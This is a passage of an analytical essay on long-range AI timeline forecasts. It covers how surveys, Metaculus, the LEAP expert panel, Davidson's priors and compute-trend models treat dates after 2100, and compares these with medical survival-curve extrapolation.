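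No respondent could have chosen either of those years. Walsh calculated medians by interpolating between the two nearest dates, so to get a median later than 2100 he needed to assign a date to the answer "after 2100". He does not say which date he used. If 45% of a group answer 2100 or earlier and another 20% answer "after 2100", the median lies a quarter of the way from 2100 to the assigned date. That is 2125 if the assigned date is 2200, and 2200 if it is 2500. The answers show only that fewer than half of the experts put the 90% date at 2100 or earlier.

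### Probability beyond a platform's last date

Metaculus, an online platform that combines and scores its users' forecasts, gives each date question a range with open or closed bounds. If the upper bound is closed, users must place all their probability inside the range. If it is open, they can place some beyond the last date, and the question can end with the answer "later than this". A question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly ended that way because the booster had not flown by 29 March 2022. The answer would have been the same if the booster had never flown.

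The platform's questions about AI have open upper bounds about two centuries away. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the combined forecast had a median of July 2032 and put 1.4% of its probability after 2199. In a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the combined forecast put 1.5% after 2200. Weakly general AI is meant to be easier to achieve, so it should be less likely to take more than two centuries. The difference is tiny and the two groups of users were not identical, but the figures do not suggest that people considered this part of the forecast carefully.

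Users also have little reason to put probability beyond 2199, because they receive their scores only when a question is settled. If general AI arrives in 2040, anyone who put 10% beyond 2199 will have had less probability to place near that year. If it never arrives, the question won't be settled until the end of 2199, when none of today's users will be alive to collect the points. A user who wants a good score within their lifetime therefore has reason to forecast as if the event were certain to happen in time. The 1.4% may understate users' doubt, and it doesn't distinguish arrival in the 23rd century from no arrival at all.

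### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while AI Impacts had planned for its own survey to take about 15 minutes.

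The panel answered a question in two parts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year, supposing that this happens. AGI had to be a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
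- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

This milestone is easier than FAOL in that it leaves out physical work and the machine can cost more than the person. A footnote in the institute's report instead describes it as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

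The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The two parts combine the same way c and G do, except that c is now the probability of agreement before 2100 rather than at any date. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall forecast.

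| Year | If agreement comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| by 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| by 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| by 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| before 2100 | 100% | 80% |
| 2100 or later, or never | – | 20% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. A heading in the institute's report refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so someone who reads only the heading will take the date to be about seven years earlier than the answers imply.

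### Why multiplying the medians is approximate

The 80% figure and the year 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers. The exact method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the products. An example with three invented forecasters shows how the results can differ.

| Forecaster | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
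| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and they multiply to 40%. But the median of the products is 27%, and with other answers it could be higher than 40%.

The multiplication is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, with those most confident about 2100 also expecting the earliest dates, because the same person is then in the middle of both lists. Panelists who are optimistic on one question are probably optimistic on the other, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could calculate the exact figure by combining each panelist's answers.

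### What the remaining 20% contains

The last row of the panel's forecast combines arrival after 2100 with no arrival at all, and the published answers do not give separate probabilities for the two. The probability that agreement has not come falls from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100, an average hazard rate of about 2% a year. If that rate continued, there would be a 10% chance of arrival between 2100 and 2135, and about a 17% chance between 2100 and 2200. If the panelists meant "never", the chance of arrival after 2100 would be zero. Everything the panel reported is consistent with both readings.

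The 20% can also include futures in which AGI exists but most panelists do not agree that it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a related criticism of an earlier question, which asked what share of the panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress. The survey team's document presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If everyone believes there is a 60% chance that all panelists will choose "rapid" and a 40% chance that none will, the expected share is 60%, but the most likely share is 100%. The team corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings still held.

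The AGI question asks whether a panel agrees, so somebody can check the outcome by polling its members. For dates near 2100 this advantage is mostly theoretical, because the panel would still have to exist.

### What a forecast assumes

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts attached the same assumption to HLMI but not to FAOL. The Forecasting Research Institute's report mentions no such assumption for AGI, so the risk of war or economic collapse could be part of why the panel's figure is no higher than 80%.

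Other conditions concern the event itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. A FAOL forecast is about capability. The LEAP definition also requires that the system be on sale, so one that a company or government keeps to itself does not count.

Governments could well delay a sale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next wave of the panel, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and 75% by 2034. Restricting a release does not stop research, but a deliberate halt to AI development would. A forecast of how fast the technology could advance if nobody stops it leaves out the possibility of such a halt.

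An assumption that hardly matters for a forecast ten years ahead can dominate one that extends for a century. Suppose that the event has a hazard rate h for as long as progress continues, and that each year there is also a chance r that progress stops for good. Both rates are constant. The probability that the event has happened by time t is

F(t) = [h / (h + r)] · [1 − e^(−(h + r)t)].

This is again c · G(t), with c = h/(h + r). In the table, r is 0.5% a year.

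| Hazard rate while progress continues | 50% date, assuming progress never stops | 50% date, allowing for a stop | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | 21 years | 88% |
| 0.8% | 87 years | 129 years | 62% |
| 0.4% | 173 years | does not exist | 44% |

The same risk of 0.5% a year moves the early date by about one year, moves the later one by 42 years, and removes the latest date, because the risk adds up to less than 10% over 20 years but 35% over 87 years. A temporary stop would affect the forecast less, since a ten-year moratorium followed by normal progress delays the date by ten years and leaves c unchanged.

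If AI progress is slow, the panel's median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The median expert attributes roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk in that scenario to AI, which implies a total risk of about 7% by 2100. This figure comes from dividing one median by another, so it is as approximate as the earlier multiplication. Even if every such catastrophe prevented AGI, that would explain only about a third of the panel's 20%. Smaller disruptions, deliberate halts, technical difficulty and disagreement among panelists would have to explain the rest.

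A conditional forecast is also harder to prove wrong. If the condition of a Metaculus question turns out to be false, the platform annuls the question and scores nobody. Likewise, if a war stopped AI research in 2060, an HLMI forecast that assumed no such war would become irrelevant rather than be refuted. Forecasts with longer horizons are more likely to become irrelevant in this way.

### Questions that would separate late from never

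Researchers could ask for c directly. A version for FAOL might have three parts:

1. What is the probability that full automation of labor will ever become feasible, at any date?
2. If it does, by what year is there a 50% chance that it has happened, and by what year a 90% chance?
3. If it does not, what is the most likely reason: that it is technically impossible, that a catastrophe ends progress, that people decide to stop, or something else?

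Suppose a respondent answers 70% to the first part, and 2090 and 2200 to the second. The overall chance is then 35% by 2090 (50% of 70%) and 63% by 2200 (90% of 70%), so it reaches 50% between those years. As long as the first answer is at least 56%, analysts can find the 50% date by interpolation, without assuming anything about the tail. The third part would show how much of the doubt is about the technology and how much is about the conditions under which people develop it.

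*Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* describes a format that already lets users forecast a date on the assumption that some yes-or-no event occurs. Asking whether a milestone will ever be reached suits a platform less well, because the question could resolve "yes" but never "no", and Metaculus discourages questions that have no clear way to resolve "no". A platform would need a fixed date, such as 2200, and the forecast would still not distinguish arrival after that date from no arrival at all. A survey can ask about "ever" because its questions don't have to be resolved.

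Asking the LEAP panel one more question would be enough to divide the 20%: if most panelists have not agreed by 2100 that AGI exists, what is the chance that it will ever exist? An answer of 90% would mean that the panel mostly expects a delay, while 10% would mean that it mostly expects AGI never to exist.

Researchers could also show respondents the curve fitted to their answers before recording it. Someone who gave the FAOL group's median answers, 0%, 2% and 10%, would see that their curve implies a 50% chance by around 2172 and a 90% chance in the 24th century. They could accept this, move the dates or lower the level at which the curve flattens. When Metaculus users enter a forecast, the page similarly shows their quartiles and the percentage they have placed beyond an open bound.

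The display could influence respondents, especially those with no firm view about the 24th century, who may accept whatever the screen shows. Researchers could measure this by showing a random half of them a curve that rises to 100% and the other half one that levels off, both fitted to the same answers. If most people in each half accept the curve they see, they have no settled belief about the tail, and neither curve should count as their forecast.

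## Late-century dates from priors and trend models

Some researchers calculate AI timelines without surveying anyone. They use either the length of time people have already tried to build the technology or trends in the resources that go into it. Both methods give a probability for any year, including years after 2100, but each needs assumptions that affect the late dates as much as the choice of curve fitted to survey answers does.

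### Laplace's rule and its generalisation

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition, like the LEAP panel's, leaves out physical work.

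Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset all values of this chance from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). He counted 64 failed years up to 2020, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036.

He rejects this result because the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of period. The chance for the first decade falls to 83% if analysts count in two-year periods instead of single years, and rises to 99% if they count in months.

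Davidson therefore lets the analyst choose the first-year chance, written here as 1/a. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(a + n). The probability of m further failures in a row is the product of the yearly chances of failure:

(a+n−1)/(a+n) × (a+n)/(a+n+1) × … × (a+n+m−2)/(a+n+m−1).

Each denominator except the last cancels with the next numerator, which leaves the survival probability

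S(m) = (a + n − 1) / (a + n − 1 + m).

Laplace's rule is the case a = 2. Davidson's full version has another adjustable number, the "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula above sets it to 1, as he usually does.

### What 70 failed years imply

Counting from 1956 to 2026 gives n = 70. With a = 300, the probability of no AGI by 2100 is 369/(369 + 74), or 83%, so the chance that it arrives by then is 17%.

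| First-year chance | By 2100 | By 2200 | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% | 71% | 2097 | 2665 |
| 1 in 50 | 38% | 59% | 2145 | 3097 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 51% | 2195 | 3547 |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 32% | 2395 | 5347 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 14% | 3095 | 11,647 |

Davidson favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. The 50% date is 900 years later at the low end of that range than at the high end.

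He bases the range on comparisons with other kinds of projects. In his list of 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, the median time to completion was 75 years. He adjusts for the list containing only successes, and on a conservative reading gives AGI a 25% chance within its first 100 years, which corresponds to 1 in 300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within 50 years, corresponds to 1 in 50. He also compares AGI to notable mathematical conjectures, which researchers resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

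The starting year matters less than the first-year chance. If serious research began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, there have been 26 failures instead of 70. This raises the chance of success by 2100 only from 17% to 19% if a = 300, but from 38% to 50% if a = 50.

### How much of the wait comes from the prior

Under this rule, the 50% date is the year 1955 + a + 2n. Each failed year therefore moves the date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the failure lowers the estimated chance of success. With a = 300, the median wait from 2026 is 369 years. It was already 299 years in 1956, before any failures, so seventy years of failure have added only 70. Under Laplace's rule, the failures account for 70 of the 71 years in the median wait.

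A date such as 2395 thus mostly reflects the initial guess about how hard the problem is. Davidson draws a similar conclusion about nearer dates. In his framework, anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The prior also determines the shape of the tail. The formula describes a log-logistic curve with p = 1, so the hazard rate falls towards zero. Halving the number of virtual successes to 0.5 makes the tail longer, and with a = 300 it raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%. Davidson finds this range broadly acceptable but says he has no strong intuitions about these probabilities.

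### Davidson's own forecast

Davidson defines a "trial" in three ways: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. Research effort and computation have both grown quickly, so a decade contains many more than ten trials under either of those definitions. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using computation.

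Davidson combines the three and gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low and high estimates for 2100 of 5% and 35%. Even the high estimate puts most of the probability on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The figures for 2100 depend on what he calls crude forecasts of research effort and computation after 2036.

An obvious objection is that the calculation uses no evidence about what AI systems can do. The number of failed years would be the same whether research since 1956 had produced nothing or had produced programs that could do 90% of a scientist's work. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this evidence the most important. He replies that his forecast is a starting point and that people should add what they know about actual progress. The more they trust this other evidence, he says, the less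 they should rely on his numbers.

He also accepts that the framework overstates the chance of AGI in the first few years, since AI systems in 2021 were clearly far from AGI. As a simple correction, he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Part of the drop comes from the shorter time remaining, and the rest comes from counting five more years as failures, even though AI improved greatly in those years. If that progress brought AGI closer, the adjustment goes in the wrong direction.

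The formula also implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, which is implausible. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that the yearly chance starts low, rises and then slowly declines. When he kept the probability for the first 100 years the same, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The results stay close because these versions assume only that at least one achievement is still missing.

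A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 explainer, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be taken literally, because the framework can be read as a direct statement of belief about the total effort required. On this reading, a first-trial probability of "1 in 300" means an even chance of success within the first 299 years, which is easier to understand but no easier to justify.

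### Comparing required and affordable computation

Davidson's framework cannot make good use of an estimate of the time or effort by which AGI will very probably exist, whereas trend models are built around such an estimate. In her 2020 draft report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra compared the computation that might be needed to train a transformative AI system with what a developer could afford each year. Her forecast ran to 2100 and left a probability of roughly one fifth that transformative AI would arrive later or never.

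The anchors are estimates of how much computation various biological processes used. Davidson puts the computation in a human brain over its first 30 years at about 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and takes from Cotra's draft an estimate of 10^41 FLOP for the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. The two differ by a factor of about 10^17, so the choice between them can determine whether a forecast falls in this century.

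Davidson's inputs show how a date after 2100 can arise. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. Davidson assumes that the price of computation will fall by a factor of 100 between 2020 and 2036, and in his aggressive scenario the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 billion. That budget would buy about 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP, far more than the brain estimate but 11 orders of magnitude less than the evolution estimate.

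If AGI requires the full 10^41 FLOP, spending stays at $100 billion, and prices keep falling by a factor of 100 every 16 years, developers could afford AGI in about 2125. If prices fall half as fast after 2036, the date is about 2215.

### Why slower growth in computing lowers the yearly chance

A trend model usually treats the requirement as uncertain. Let x(t) be the number of orders of magnitude of computation that developers can afford in year t, and let G(x) be the probability that this amount is enough. The CDF is F(t) = G(x(t)), and the probability of arrival per year is

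f(t) = g(x) · dx/dt,

where g(x) is the probability per order of magnitude and dx/dt is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. When growth in computing slows, f(t) falls in proportion, even if nobody has learned anything new about the requirement.

Spending on the largest training runs cannot keep growing at its past rate. According to Davidson, it rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Starting from $4.6 million in 2020, tenfold growth every two years would reach $100 billion around 2029 and $100 trillion around 2035, roughly the world economy's yearly output. Once spending levels off, only cheaper hardware and better methods can continue the trend.

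Suppose that in 2026 the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 15 orders of magnitude. If affordable computation grows by half an order of magnitude a year until 2036, the chance of arrival by then is 33%. The table compares three growth rates after 2036. The middle rate is Davidson's price trend, and the lowest is about one doubling every ten years.

| Orders of magnitude per year after 2036 | Probability of arrival per year | By 2100 | 50% date |
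|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 100% | 2041 |
| 0.125 | 0.8% | 87% | 2056 |
| 0.03 | 0.2% | 46% | 2119 |

The belief about the requirement is the same in every row, so the 78-year gap between the first and last dates comes entirely from the different assumptions about growth after 2036.

Davidson's framework gives an even longer tail when growth in research effort stops. In one calculation, research effort grows by 4.3% a year until 2100, and the number of researchers then stays constant. The probability that AGI has still not arrived is 67% after 150 years of effort, 60% after 300 and 51% after 10,000. The framework counts each 1% increase in total research as a trial, and with a constant number of researchers, each increase takes longer than the last.

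### Algorithmic progress and AI-assisted research

Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less computation, so many models use "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. This is about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, nearly twice the effect of falling prices in his projection.

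If algorithms had improved at that rate since 2020 and continued to do so, the date in the evolution example would be 2057 instead of 2125. One image-recognition test is weak evidence for a trend lasting decades, and algorithmic progress may also slow when the number of researchers and the computation available for experiments grow more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and human labor to slow, so they expect slower progress, not counting the effect of AI systems that do AI research.

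AI-assisted research could reverse that conclusion. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it offsets a fall in the underlying pace to 59% of its former level (1 ÷ 1.7). A larger speed-up would raise the yearly chance of arrival even while spending levelled off. The argument for a peak followed by a long decline therefore holds only if growth in computing slows before AI can do much of the research. A forecaster who expects AI to stall just short of that point can use a trend model to defend a date in the next century, but if AI is expected to pass it, the model will usually give a date within a few years of that point.

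### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds this feedback into its model and regularly revises its forecasts. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

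The original model relied on the length of coding tasks that AI systems could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

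By November, the group expected faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

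Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations and full model put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods draw on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland and colleagues published the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

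These forecasts do not directly contradict the survey's 2116 date for full automation of labor (FAOL), because FAOL also covers physical occupations. But they are hard to reconcile with it, for the same reason Mowshowitz doubts the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

### What a late percentile represents

Uncertainty about the model's parameters explains only part of its late tail. In the simplified uplift calculation, raising the doubling time from five months to ten delays the Automated Coder from May 2028 to early 2030. Delaying it to 2100 would require a doubling time of more than 17 years. A forecaster who accepts an exponential trend with a doubling time measured in months therefore can't get a date after 2100 by making reasonable changes to the doubling time.

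Slower progress could produce such a date if the trend itself ended, for example because growth in computing stopped or AI systems could not learn some necessary skill. Lifland and colleagues clarified in August, however, that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also call for companies to pause or slow frontier AI development, but a pause of several decades would make the forecasts irrelevant without refuting them, because they are conditional on no such pause.

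The forecasters also allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. In August, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. About half of the 20% he left for dates after January 2035 therefore came from his own adjustment rather than from the model.

The November update shows that model error can be large and can also go in the other direction. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the model's range was too narrow. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent researchers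 test the assumptions of influential models of this kind and compare their predictions with outcomes.

A forecaster who distrusts a trend model needs a fallback, which can determine all the late dates. Suppose the forecaster gives 80% weight to a trend model in which AGI is practically certain by 2100, and 20% to Davidson's rule with a = 300. The rule gives an 83% probability to the years after 2100, so the combination gives them 20% × 83%, or about 17%. The combined forecast reaches 90% only in 2395, when the rule reaches 50%. The 90% date moves to 2764 if the rule has 30% weight, and to before 2100 if it has 10%.

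## How extrapolated curves and long-range forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast for 2116 yet, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from medical extrapolations that researchers later checked, long-range forecasts in other fields, and changes in the AI Impacts forecasts between survey waves.

### Survival curves in medicine

Cancer trials often end while many patients are still alive. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, needs to know how much a drug extends life on average, and that average depends on the patients who live longest. Drug companies therefore fit a curve to the trial results and extend it over the patients' lifetimes.

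Latimer (2011), in *Survival Analysis for Economic Evaluations Alongside Clinical Trials*, wrote guidance for NICE's Decision Support Unit on extrapolating survival curves beyond the end of a trial. He describes this as making "inferences about the tails of probability distributions" from partial or even absent information. He advises analysts to check how well a curve fits the trial data, but considers it even more important to justify the extrapolated part using other data, biology or clinicians' opinions. In his review of past cancer appraisals, he found that the vast majority had not chosen their curves systematically. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020) added guidance on more adaptable curves in *Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis*.

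Researchers can check how well such extrapolations work when a trial continues after the first analysis. For *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020) used a trial of avelumab, an immunotherapy, in 88 patients with advanced Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. They fitted curves to the data available at four points, when every surviving patient had been followed for at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months.

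They considered six standard families of curves and several splines, which are curves made of smoothly joined pieces. The death rate in the trial rose and then fell, so they rejected the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz curves, which cannot follow that pattern. The table shows what three of the remaining curves predicted for survival at 36 months. The observed figure was 32.1%.

| Minimum follow-up | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Spline with one internal knot |
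|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21.9% | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| 18 months | 23.4% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| 24 months | 26.1% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

With 12 months of follow-up, all three curves matched 12-month survival to within one percentage point but underestimated 36-month survival by 7 to 12 points. The lognormal scored best on all four of the study's measures of fit, which penalise complexity, but the spline's prediction of 36-month survival was closer. *Slipping Away*, a study of kidney cancer treatments, likewise found that the curves with the best fit scores were not the closest to the final data.

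Curves that fit a complicated pattern more closely can still extrapolate poorly. Bullement, Latimer and Bell Gorrod, in *Survival Extrapolation in Cancer Immunotherapy*, revisited NICE's assessment of ipilimumab, a melanoma drug. They fitted curves to data with at least three years of follow-up and compared the predictions with survival at five years. Standard curves and splines substantially underestimated five-year survival. The only two models that came close used information from outside the trial. One used a registry of other patients, and the other assumed that a fraction of patients were cured and would die at the same rate as the general population.

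A cured fraction lets a survival curve level off, as a probability of "never" does in an AI forecast. The two melanoma models that passed the test at five years diverged considerably afterward, so the test did not show which was right about the later years.

### When medical extrapolations work

Many extrapolations do better than these. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) checked the survival curves that companies had submitted to NICE for immunotherapies against later trial data. The ten curves that could be compared were tested an average of nine months beyond the original data. They underestimated survival by 1.9 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 too high. The review describes this as reasonably accurate, but nine months is a short test for curves that NICE uses to estimate lifetime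 survival.

Extrapolation is also easier when most of the events have already happened. *Estimating the lifelong health impact and financial burdens* extended the survival curves of about 43,000 lung cancer patients from 7 years to 13 and overestimated mean survival by only 1% to 8%, depending on the type of cancer. Average survival over the 13 years was one to a little over two years, so the extrapolation applied to only a small minority of patients.

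In *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023) tested how well survival curves predict when few deaths have been recorded. They used data on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and treated follow-up as if it had stopped early. In one group, with an average age of 74, there were at most three years of data and 77% of the patients' survival times were still incomplete. Estimated mean survival ranged from 5 to 22.5 years, depending on the curve. The upper figure implies that these patients would live well into their nineties on average. The errors shrank with longer follow-up and were low with eight or more years of data.

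*Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks* found a similar improvement with more data in 15 groups of Swedish cancer patients. With two or three years of data, even the best model estimated mean survival over ten years to within 0.1 years in no more than half of the groups. With five years of data, the best model did so in all 15. Predicting the share of patients alive at ten years was harder. Even with five years of data, the best model came within one percentage point in only seven groups.

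A method can also predict well in one case and much less well in a closely related one. *The "hazards" of extrapolating survival curves* (Davies, Briggs and colleagues, 2013) checked predictions of how long two types of artificial hip would last. The original predictions used eight years of data, and the paper compared them with data covering sixteen. They were very good for one hip and much poorer for the other.

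### What carries over to survey forecasts

In the half of the 2023 survey that asked about fixed years, the average answer gave a 75% probability that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come after 2073, the last year in the question, or never. In that respect, the forecast resembles the myeloma group with three years of data more than the lung cancer patients. The 50% date is 93 years after the survey, almost twice as far ahead as 2073, and several of the medical studies tested extrapolations over a similar multiple of the original period. The 80% date of 2843 is more than 16 times as far ahead as 2073, and none of the medical studies tested an extrapolation that long.

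The comparison with medical trials has limits. Trials observe deaths, so a correct extrapolation predicts how many patients will survive. Surveys record opinions about an event that has not happened, so even a correct extrapolation predicts only what respondents would have said about later years, and those answers could still be wrong. Doctors can also use registries and life tables to rule out impossible tails, but no comparable records exist for the automation of all work.

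Analysts can at least test whether a curve fitted to respondents' answers for shorter horizons predicts their answers for longer ones. The average answers that Adamczewski published for the fixed-years framing allow a rough version of this test. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the averages were 18.3% for 10 years and 35% for 20. For full automation of labor (FAOL), they were 6% and 12%. The table shows what curves through each pair of points predict for the last horizon in each question.

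| Question | Average answer | Gamma prediction | Lognormal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 28% | 25% |

The gamma curve is too high both times, and the lognormal, which has a heavier tail, is almost exactly right. Only the HLMI result clearly distinguishes the two curves, because rounding in the published averages is enough to obscure the difference for FAOL.

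Disagreement between respondents lengthens the tail of their average, so this does not show that AI Impacts should have fitted lognormal curves to individual answers. A better test would refit each respondent's curve without the last answer and compare its prediction with that answer. The survey's raw data would allow this, but the test would only cover predictions up to 50 years ahead.

### Judgements over ten years or more

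Even a curve that represents respondents' beliefs perfectly is only as accurate as those beliefs. In a study published in 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the probability, within 5, 10 and 25 years, that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance of being right.

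Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts. Expert judgement can therefore be of some use over 25 years, but only on some subjects. It is unclear whether forecasting full automation is more like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons or changes in borders. Specialists could study countries that had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988, but no one has ever automated every occupation.

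Studies of this kind are rare. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found that most historical forecasts were too vague to score or lacked probabilities, and that it was often unclear how seriously the forecasters had meant them. He concluded that we can learn little from the record about how well people forecast that far ahead, so his review doesn't show that long-range forecasts fail.

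Predictions about AI also have a poor record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed.

The study is better evidence that experts lack a reliable way of dating human-level AI than that they always expect it too soon. The failed predictions were too early, but people who publish predictions about AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than the average researcher, which limits how far these errors support later dates. A survey reduces this bias by inviting everyone who published at certain venues.

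### AI forecasts that can already be checked

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with a lack of benchmarks that stay difficult. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to the review.

Several of the forecasts that have resolved predicted dates that were too late. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the forecast was a 50% chance that AI could write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were writing them by 2023. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

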